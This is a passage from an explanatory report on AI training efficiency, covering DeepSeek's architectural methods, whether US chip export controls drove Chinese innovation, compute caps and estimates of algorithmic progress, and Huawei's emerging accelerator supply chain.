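An ordinary, or "dense", model uses all its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of each layer into separate small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the highest-scoring ones. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token.

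DeepSeek's version is "fine-grained", meaning it has many small experts instead of a few large ones. Each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that handles every token. There are about 400 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 256, but only 120 ways to choose 2 from 16, so the model can match experts to tokens much more precisely.

If the router sends too much work to a few experts, the chips that hold them fall behind while the other chips sit idle. Engineers usually prevent this by penalising uneven use during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable number to each expert's score when the router selects experts. After each training step, the software lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

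Zhao and colleagues put the computation needed for training at 250 billion operations per token for V3, 394 billion for a dense Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters, and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. A disadvantage of V3's design is that its experts take up the memory of many chips, so tokens have to be sent between chips to reach them.

### Calculating with 8-bit numbers

Most labs trained large models with 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit number takes half the memory, and chips that support 8-bit numbers can in theory calculate twice as fast. But 8 bits can represent only 256 different values. Software therefore scales a whole table of numbers to fit the available range. If one number is much larger than the rest, this scaling can leave too few values to tell the others apart.

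DeepSeek's engineers scaled the numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, so an outlier reduces precision only in its own group. They also found that Nvidia's chip kept running totals with too little precision, which caused errors of nearly 2 percent in one test. Their software therefore moves the totals to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 numbers. In tests on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit training. The most sensitive calculations still use more bits.

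### Communicating and calculating at once

To make the H800 comply with US rules, Nvidia cut the bandwidth between chips in the same server from the H100's 900 gigabytes per second to 400, as Zhao and colleagues describe. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of these chips, eight to a server, and spread each layer's experts over eight servers. Moving tokens between the servers took about as long as the calculations.

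A scheduling method called DualPipe hides most of this delay. It divides the work into small batches, and the chip calculates on one batch while the data of another travels. If communication and calculation take an hour each, the job takes two hours when they alternate and one hour when they overlap perfectly.

DeepSeek made two other changes to reduce traffic. It sent each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slow connection to each server once, and faster connections inside the server then carry it to the right chips. The engineers also avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits single calculations among a server's chips, which must then constantly exchange results. To fit the model into memory without it, they recalculated some intermediate results when needed instead of storing them.

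### Looking back at only part of a long text

Latent attention shrinks the cache, but the model still compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, introduced in 2025, uses a small "indexer" to score the earlier tokens quickly. The model then runs the full calculation on only the highest-scoring tokens.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a further step, in which the model merges neighbouring tokens into shared entries and then picks the most relevant ones. At a context length of one million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27 percent of the operations per new token and 10 percent of the cache that V3.2 needed. By September 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had reduced the cache to about 890 bytes per token, according to Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026). V3 needed almost eighty times as much.

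Other Chinese labs have combined similar methods. Moonshot's Kimi team announced in July 2026 that its K3 model uses 16 of 896 experts at a time and converts compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of K3's 93 layers replace the growing cache with a fixed-size memory, and the other 24 use a form of latent attention.

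Alibaba's Qwen Team reports an even larger gain in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). Its new model uses a third as many parameters per token as Alibaba's previous flagship and was trained on a third as many tokens, so training took about a ninth of the operations. The new model beat the flagship on eight of fourteen tests and trailed it by at most 2.6 points on the others.

### What the $5.6 million figure covers

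V3 became famous for its low training cost. DeepSeek's report calculates it from the hours for which its chips ran:

2,664,000 (main training) + 119,000 (longer texts) + 5,000 (final adjustments) = 2,788,000 GPU hours.

At an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, this comes to $5.576 million. That figure covers only one successful training run, not the full development of the model. The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, which included trials of 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. It also excludes salaries and the training of a separate R1-series reasoning model, whose skills DeepSeek transferred to V3.

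In a year, 2,048 chips can supply about 17.9 million GPU hours, worth about $36 million at the same price. The V3 run used less than a sixth of those hours. If DeepSeek used the remaining hours for research, that research cost over five times as much as the run. The company also owned the 10,000 older A100 chips that Lin and Heim describe.

The figure is still good evidence that V3 was cheap to train once the engineers had worked out the methods. But it doesn't measure how much a lab has to spend to find such methods, so it is little evidence of whether a poor lab could have found them.

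### Which methods answer the H800's limits

| Method | What it mainly saves | Does it answer a limit specific to the H800? |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | Memory | No |
| Fine-grained experts | Operations per token | No |
| 8-bit training | Operations and memory | No |
| DualPipe | Waiting time | Partly |
| Four-server limit | Traffic between servers | Partly |
| Avoiding tensor parallelism | Traffic within a server | Yes |
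| Sparse attention | Operations and memory on long texts | No |

Zhao and colleagues present DualPipe and the four-server limit as responses to the H800. But Nvidia slowed the connections inside each server, while these two methods mostly deal with traffic between servers, which a cluster of H100s would have too. Connections inside a server are about four times as fast as those between servers on the H800, and would be about nine times as fast on the H100, so sending a token to each server only once would still make sense. The V3 report says DualPipe also helps where communication is light.

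Avoiding tensor parallelism is the clearest response to the export rules, because that technique depends on the connections that Nvidia slowed. It is also the least useful discovery for anyone else, since a lab with H100s has less need to avoid tensor parallelism. This is the kind of local progress that Atkinson and Stiglitz described. DeepSeek also removed the four-server limit in V4 and redesigned how it divides the work among chips.

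Some of the methods would have been more useful without the restrictions. Zhao and colleagues calculate that communication between DeepSeek's servers limits a model like V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user. On Nvidia's GB200 system, which connects 72 chips at high speed, the theoretical limit is about 1,200. Moonshot also recommends running K3 on systems that connect at least 64 accelerators. Mixture of experts therefore complements fast hardware. By Acemoglu's reasoning, a shortage of that hardware should have made labs less interested in the method, even though it saves operations.

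### Ideas older than the controls

Google's GShard model used a mixture of experts in 2020, two years before the United States restricted chip sales to China as a whole. It had over 600 billion parameters and sent each token to two experts, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). In 2019, Noam Shazeer proposed shrinking the key-value cache by sharing one set of keys and values among several parts of the attention calculation. Zhao and colleagues credit this line of work as an inspiration.

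The shortage can't have caused ideas that came before it, but it could have caused later refinements such as latent attention and DeepSeek's fine-grained experts, which both date from 2024. Their timing fits the claim that scarcity led to them, but it also fits the ordinary course of research, in which someone improves on a promising idea a few years later.

New hardware explains the timing of 8-bit training better than scarcity does. The method needs chips that can calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers. The A100 could not do this, but the H100 and H800 could, and Nvidia supplied software for it. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek was the first to train a large open model this way. It could do so only because American rules had let it buy the H800. A stricter embargo in 2022 would probably have delayed this method.

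### Similar methods at unrestricted labs

Labs that could get any chips they wanted also worked on reducing memory use. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the designs of open models by date. Google's Gemma 2 in 2024 used full attention in only half its layers and limited attention to nearby tokens in the rest, and Gemma 3 reduced the share with full attention to one layer in six. In 2025 Nvidia released a model that replaced much of its attention with a mechanism that needs fewer computing resources.

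None of these is latent attention, which Google, Meta and Mistral did not use in their open models of 2024. So DeepSeek found something that these labs had not published. They might well have found it soon themselves, since they were looking for savings in the same part of the model. A leading American lab may already have found it and kept it private, as Lin and Heim suggest.

Labs that don't face the controls also use the design. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with the same number of layers and experts as V3. Its developers chose components that had worked well in other large models. Because they imitated an existing design, the model doesn't show that Korean researchers would have invented it, but it does show that the design can be worth using without a shortage like China's.

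Comparing labs within China may be more informative. Alibaba faced the same national rules as DeepSeek, but its Qwen2 and Qwen3 models (2024 and 2025) used the same method of sharing keys and values as Meta's Llama 3. If the shortage were enough to produce DeepSeek's latent attention, Alibaba should have had a similar reason to develop it.

### Chips bought despite the controls

DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought Nvidia's chips while the sales were legal, and so did others in China. Gregory Allen told the US Congress that an "enormous number" of H800s and similar chips reached China in the year before the rules changed in October 2023. Nvidia disclosed total sales to China of more than $9 billion over that year. In 2026 large Chinese companies were increasingly buying Nvidia's restricted B300 chips directly, according to a Chinese news report summarised in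 ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026).

These purchases weaken the claim that DeepSeek invented its methods because it had hardly any chips. DeepSeek may also have needed the chips it bought to invent those methods, because engineers test their ideas on chips.

But the controls did limit DeepSeek in at least one way. Zhao and colleagues write that the network they designed for V3 could connect 16,384 chips, but they deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". This is the best direct evidence that the rules, and not just the budget, kept the training cluster small.

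DeepSeek's engineers might have been just as interested in efficiency with eight times as many chips, because each saving would have applied to all of them. Whether they would have been depends on how quickly the benefits of extra compute diminish, which DeepSeek's papers don't measure.

### The pace of improvement after 2022

If the shortage caused additional discoveries, efficiency should have improved faster than before. DeepSeek has no earlier period for comparison, because Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023, after the first national chip controls. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), a May interview with Liang, introduces DeepSeek as a new company.

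Lin and Heim give a long-run rate from the research group Epoch AI that can serve as a rough yardstick. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, efficiency rises 2.8-fold in a year. Moonshot claims a 2.5-fold improvement between K2, released in July 2025, and K3, released a year later, which is slightly below the trend. Alibaba's ninefold saving is far above it. Its previous flagship also dates from 2026, so the trend would have produced at most a twofold gain in that time.

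Neither comparison is precise. Alibaba compared its new model with its own older one, which may have used more training data than it needed, on fourteen tests that Alibaba chose. A gain looks larger when the older model was inefficient, and this also affects the comparison for V3. V3 needs a tenth of the operations per token of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released only five months earlier, but Meta had chosen a dense design even though mixture of experts was already well known. Results from 2026 are also weak evidence of the effect of rules that began in 2022, because other things changed in between. For example, Moonshot reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on making its chip software faster.

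The evidence that researchers changed what they worked on is clearer. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them with little training. They describe this as an association, not proof that the controls caused the shift. The finding fits Hicks's theory about the direction of invention but doesn't show that invention sped up, and many of these topics concern using existing models rather than training better ones.

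### What the researchers say

Liang said that the chip embargo was DeepSeek's main constraint. This fits the sceptics' view better than the claim that scarcity helped, because it implies that DeepSeek would have achieved more without the embargo. The embargo could still have pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency while holding it back overall.

According to *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026), Liang told investors in 2026 that China was six to eighteen months behind the United States, mainly because it lacked computing power, not talent. The remarks come from a leaked transcript, and *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) describes them only as "widely attributed" to him. Liang also had a reason to stress the shortage, since he wanted the investors' money partly to buy compute. But DeepSeek's V4 paper also says that the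 model is about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

The strongest testimony that the chip shortage did matter comes from a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, including Liang. They write that they chose several features of V3 to suit the H800's limits. They also cite cost as a motive, grouping DeepSeek with Mistral, a French start-up not subject to chip controls, as small teams that can't afford the huge clusters Google and Meta use.

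V4's engineers said they wanted to let models handle very long texts and reason for longer, which takes too much computation with ordinary attention. Any developer of AI agents has this problem. More chips would ease it, but the computation needed would still rise steeply as texts get longer.

### Money, prices and talent

A lack of money can have the same effect as a lack of chips. *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026) reports that DeepSeek had relied entirely on Liang's personal wealth until the spring of 2026. By November it had raised 105.5 billion yuan, or more than $15 billion, according to TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*. So DeepSeek had far less money than its American rivals for most of the time it was developing its famous methods.

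Yet money was probably not DeepSeek's main constraint. In 2024 the company had no plans to raise any, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, although investors would presumably have been interested. It also kept improving efficiency after it became rich. Huxiu reports that an update to V4.1-Flash in October 2026 cut the cost of a typical task from 3.3 yuan to 1.3. The chip shortage could explain this, because a Chinese lab can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips even when it has the money, but so could competition on price.

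DeepSeek started a price war in China by charging very little for access to its models, as ChinaTalk describes. A smaller cache lets one chip serve more customers at once, so latent attention and sparse attention lower the cost of each answer. A lab in a price war would want these savings even if chips were plentiful. American companies compete on price too, but many of their customers pay extra for the most capable model, which a lab several months behind the frontier can't offer.

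Chinese labs may also have saved compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. If part of a lab's efficiency came from distillation, it depended on another developer first using the compute to train the stronger model.

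The chip shortage may have made both DeepSeek and Alibaba want to save compute, but talent helps to explain why one lab found a method and the other did not. DeepSeek's researchers designed latent attention in 2024. Alibaba, a much larger company under the same export rules, kept an older method for at least another year. The Qwen Team acknowledges that Alibaba's sparse attention of 2026 followed DeepSeek's approach.

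## Can efficiency research continue when compute is scarce or capped?

Researchers need compute to find ways of saving compute. To test an idea for a better training method, they usually train a few small models with it and a few without. If the idea helps, the lab tries it on larger models before risking it in a full training run, because some improvements shrink or disappear as models grow. A lab that loses half its chips has to test fewer ideas or test them only on smaller models. How much this slows its research depends on how much compute it takes to find good ideas and whether its researchers can manage with fewer experiments.

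### What 36 innovations took to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, made the first empirical estimate of how much compute researchers use to develop algorithmic innovations. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed 36 innovations behind the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it. Barnett also recorded hardware capacity, meaning how many operations per second the researchers' chips could perform together.

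| Innovation | Year | Operations | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the basic design of most language models | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | Under 0.1 |
| PTD-P, a way to divide training among many chips | 2021 | Negligible | About 480 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| FP8-LM, a method for training with 8-bit numbers | 2023 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 16 |
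| DeepSeek's latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | Not known |

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Eight of these do the same calculation more efficiently, so engineers don't have to train a whole model to check that it still learns as well. Engineers may still need many chips at once, as with PTD-P.

For the other 27, the number of operations grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year. Computing performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth.

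Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations could have been developed under a compute cap. One hypothetical cap limited researchers to the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and another limited them to eight H100s. Each would have ruled out only about half the innovations. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He thinks the same of US chip controls, because rival countries probably already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

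DeepSeek's own figures support the point about existing hardware. Its main V3 training run used 2,048 chips and took about 250 billion operations for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.7 × 10^24 in total. Working at the same speed, those chips could have run the published experiments on latent attention in a little over two days.

### What the published experiments leave out

Barnett's list covers about a decade, and the older innovations took much less compute to develop. All eight innovations from 2024 took more operations than the GPT-2 cap would have allowed. The estimate for the eight-chip cap rests on the 23 innovations whose hardware Barnett could determine, none of them from 2024. So a cap that would have permitted half of past innovations might permit far fewer new ones. If the trends continue to 2028, Barnett expects the median innovation to need about 1,000 H100s and, excluding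 those with negligible requirements, 10^24 operations. Caps at those levels could slow progress, although they would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used for frontier training in 2025.

The count also gives every innovation equal weight. The Transformer and a small improvement to load balancing each count as one, so half the innovations could account for much more or much less than half the progress.

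Papers mostly report experiments that worked. If a lab tries ten ideas that each take a similar amount of compute and only one works, the published figure covers about a tenth of the compute the lab used. Barnett also leaves out the later work to confirm that an innovation holds up in larger models, and the earlier research that made it possible. Closed labs such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which often work at the largest scale, are missing too. These omissions all make research appear to have used less compute than it did.

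But researchers with plenty of compute had little reason to economise on their experiments. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller tests and stop the unpromising ones sooner. Barnett's figures are therefore a lower limit on the compute researchers used, but they may have needed less.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives some idea of what people can do with very little hardware. Contestants try to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s, the same hardware as in Barnett's cap. They set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, according to *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, which summarises an analysis by the AI evaluation organisation METR. Research clearly continues at this scale, but contestants can also draw on methods that others developed with far more compute, and a technique that speeds up a small model may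 not help a large one.

### How fast algorithms improve

Epoch AI's estimate of a 2.8-fold gain each year is the best-known measure of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with two similar figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year, and a study of open-model prices estimated it at threefold.

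These figures describe an industry whose compute was growing quickly. With data and model size held fixed, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year. The difference matters because a capped lab would have to make progress without the compute growth that accompanied past gains.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the historical efficiency gains by experiment. They trained small Transformers, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so some of the improvements overlap.

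Epoch AI had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. At a fairly easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. They extended these trends to the compute that notable models used in 2023 and estimated three gains:

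352 (early Transformers instead of LSTMs) × 3.7 (a better balance between model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360.

The first two gains are larger for models trained with more compute. Measured in doublings, they make up 88 percent of the total gain. For models trained with only 10^16 operations, the gain might be just 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. A company with little compute would therefore have gained much less from the same discoveries than a company with a lot.

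These are long extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap.

### Finding a method and benefiting from it

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress, which seems to contradict Barnett. Part of the disagreement disappears if we separate discovering a method from benefiting from it. Google's researchers developed the Transformer on one machine whose eight chips together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100, so Barnett's caps would not have stopped them. But if everyone had stayed at that scale, the Transformer would have been a useful improvement rather than the largest single gain in Gundlach and colleagues' account.

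Other discoveries need scale from the start. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published rules for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. The rules recommended too little data, partly because the experiments used small models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected the rules in 2022, after experiments that took about 10^23 operations by Barnett's estimate. A lab limited to small experiments might have kept using the wrong rules. It might also have rejected a good method because the benefit was too small to notice in small experiments.

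Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how much a freeze in training compute might reduce efficiency gains. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 the next. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company had used the new methods with only 10^25 operations, the old ones might have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, which would make the new methods 2.5 times as efficient at constant compute. Davidson thinks the difference is small in practice because companies probably compare their methods every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time.

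This argument is reasonable for a freeze at the current level. A cap far below that level would do more damage, because labs would also lose some of the benefit of methods they already had.

Progress at a fixed scale could come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models, using no more than 10^19 operations each, with every combination of methods and public datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient overall, or about 1.9 times as efficient each year.

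Patel and Han warn that carefully selecting data may help large models less, since these models have room to learn from lower-quality text too. They also think the main achievement of model research was to make larger training runs possible. That work would lose much of its purpose if compute were capped, while work on data would keep its value.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
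| Amodei's guess | Frontier methods in 2025 | About 4× |
| Epoch AI | Published language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to the compute of notable models | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Small models with the methods and data of different years | About 1.9× |
| Gundlach | Models with fixed data and size | 1.6× |

The lower figures are probably a better guide to what a lab with fixed compute could achieve. Even a 1.6-fold gain each year compounds to more than tenfold in five years, so a cap would slow progress without stopping it.

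### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

A lab short of compute can hire more people to design better experiments. Economists measure how well this works with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The higher σ is, the more easily researchers can replace compute. When σ is near zero, a lab with too few chips gains almost nothing by hiring.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

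dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(C, L)^λ,

where A is the quality of the algorithms, C is research compute and L is researchers' labour. F combines the two into research effort, and σ determines how easily one replaces the other. θ sets the overall speed. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so Whitfill and Wu looked at how far the labs shifted from people to compute. The shift was large, implying an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58. On this estimate, a lab can replace compute with labour fairly easily.

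They then tried a second model, in which research depends on how many experiments a lab can run at close to the scale of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though each computing operation became cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

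Suppose compute and labour start with equal weight in research effort, and a lab loses half its research compute. If σ is 2.58, research effort falls by 27 percent, and the lab can restore it by hiring 62 percent more researchers. Even after losing 90 percent of its research compute, it could recover by expanding to two and a half times its original staff. If σ is zero, losing half the compute halves research effort, and hiring more researchers does not restore any of it.

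The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations. They knew how OpenAI split its spending between research and training in 2024, and assumed the same split for every lab in every year. This assumption is a particular problem for the second model, because the split determines how many large experiments a lab can run. Labs may also have bought more compute because they planned larger models, not because it became cheaper.

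The second model also suggests that a chip embargo and a cap on training runs would affect research differently. If a cap makes every lab train smaller models, experiments near the size of those models need less compute, so a lab can run more of them with the same research compute. A lab under an embargo doesn't get this benefit if it has to keep up with rivals whose models are still growing.

### When AI does the research

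Once AI systems can do research, compute supplies labour as well as experiments. Whitfill and Wu write total labour as

L = H + A × I / c,

where H is human labour, I is the compute available for running AI researchers and c is the compute each one needs at the starting level of efficiency. Take a lab with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run 4,000 AI systems that are just as good. If it loses half its chips, its workforce falls from 5,000 to 3,000, and it can also run only half as many experiments. Before automation, it would have kept its whole workforce. A chip shortage therefore hurts an automated lab more than a human one.

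The larger effect of better algorithms is that they could speed up research even when nobody adds chips. If the lab doubles its efficiency, the same chips can run 8,000 AI researchers, who may then find further improvements. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this process can accelerate without limit if σ and φ + λ are both above 1. If σ is below 1, the growing workforce ends up waiting for experiments. Progress could then accelerate only if φ were above 1, meaning that each gain made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 fairly implausible.

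Later work has not resolved this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology, which lets each chip do more research and lets AI take over tasks that only humans could do before. But its model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, the main issue for a restricted lab. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* holds compute fixed, much as a hardware cap would, but its results depend heavily on a quantity that nobody can measure yet. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that thousands of AI researchers are useful only if a lab can divide a project among them, and that finding better ways to do so may become the limiting factor.

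AI already does enough research work for the type of cap to matter. METR (2026) cites two self-reported estimates, one that AI makes researchers about twice as productive and one that it makes them about four times as productive, though both original reports urge caution. A cap on training alone would let labs run as many AI systems to do research as they could afford, while a cap on hardware would limit those too.

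### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's record gives little support to the idea that scarcity is the main source of better methods. If it were, labs with the most compute should make slow progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published in November 2026, reports how well 13 of the company's models predicted a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code after pretraining alone. The measure is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and lower is better.

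*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits a line with one bend to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

The faster decline could come from better algorithms, better data, more compute or a combination. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time together with much more compute. If so, the sudden improvement was partly delayed progress, and it also fits Gundlach and colleagues' view that methods and scale work together.

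The measure also has problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's early models did not all divide text into tokens the same way, which may distort the comparison, and that the sample of code is small. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effects of later training. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 almost three years after GPT-4, and it is far more capable, yet the two models have similar losses. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability show no matching break in 2026.

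The record shows that a company with abundant compute can improve its pretraining very quickly. But the same company also made little progress in pretraining for years, so abundant compute doesn't guarantee fast progress.

### Thresholds that trigger duties and caps that forbid training

Most existing laws that mention training compute don't limit it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risks, and requires its developer to assess and reduce them. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report critical incidents. A company that meets these duties can train as large a model as it likes. The rules add some cost to large training runs, but they don't make compute scarce, so they are unlikely to prompt much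 research into saving it.

A hard cap would forbid training above a limit. Barnett describes one version that gives each developer a budget of operations, such as 10^21 a month, and another that limits the hardware a developer may own and use, such as five H100s. The two versions would favour different research. All nine innovations with negligible requirements would fit under a cap on operations, but at least five of them used more hardware than eight H100s. Those five help developers train on many chips or fit large models into memory, which would matter much less to anyone limited to eight chips. A hardware cap would instead favour methods that make a small cluster more productive and experiments that can run slowly.

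The leading labs have discussed limits based on results instead of compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that Pachocki proposed common limits on pretraining loss. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. A more efficient lab gets a better model under a compute cap, but under a loss limit it reaches the same limit with less compute and then has to wait.

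Research would continue under a limit on pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concerns that labs could put more effort into reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that follows pretraining and has safety problems of its own, and could use the time to find better training methods. Reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. A limit on pretraining could therefore redirect research and leave labs ready to advance quickly once the limit rose. Whether they would be further ahead than without the limit depends on how much they would have learned from the larger models they did not train.

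Some proponents of hard caps also want to limit algorithm research, because a fixed cap becomes less effective as methods improve. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100 times as much compute as a cap allows. If efficiency triples every year, roughly the rate Barnett uses, developers could reach that capability under the cap in a little over four years. If efficiency improves only 1.6-fold a year, it would take almost ten. Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but that would restrict more and more ordinary uses of AI.

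Barnett therefore argues that governments would probably need to combine compute caps with other measures, such as legal frameworks. In November 2025 Barnett and others at MIRI proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. The research restrictions would, by design, block efficiency gains that could otherwise offset a cap. They would also be much harder to enforce than a limit on large training runs, because some of the research takes only a few chips, and governments would have to decide which efficiency research is dangerous and which only makes existing AI cheaper.

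## Have chip controls created a second supply chain for AI accelerators?

China now has a second supply chain for AI accelerators, but it is small and still relies on foreign machines and memory. Huawei designs the chips, the Shanghai foundry SMIC makes a growing share of them, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT is starting to supply the fast memory these chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. US controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei and its suppliers, but they are also a major reason these firms produce so little.

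### From the Entity List to the Ascend 950

After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, Google could no longer supply its apps and services for new Huawei phones. Huawei announced its own operating system, HarmonyOS, within three months, although the first phone versions still used Android code. TSMC, which made the best of the chips Huawei designed, was harder to replace. In 2020 a new US rule stopped TSMC from using American equipment to make Huawei's chips without a licence.

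In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. The measurement in the name refers to a generation of manufacturing, and a smaller number usually means that more transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, fit on the same area. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) concluded in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the US controls were failing. But TSMC had begun mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind.

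Huawei's Ascend accelerators and CANN, the software for programming them, also date from 2018. Huawei was therefore already designing AI chips when the sanctions forced it to find new suppliers for them. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, told its 2025 conference that the company had to build a domestic supply chain or risk obsolescence, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*.

Huawei's 2025 roadmap scheduled the Ascend 950 for 2026, the 960 for 2027 and the 970 for 2028, with performance doubling each time. In September 2026 it presented a faster version. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the new target at a sevenfold gain over two generations, partly from designing the chips for less precise numbers. Two months later, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, thanked President Trump through the New York Times and predicted that China would overtake the United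 States in chips (Stan, 2026, *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump*). Ren has an obvious interest in making the controls look futile.

### Making the processor

The processor in an accelerator consists of one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because many of the 910C's came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature.

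Small dies help because one defect can ruin a whole die. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies that work is

yield = e^(−D × area),

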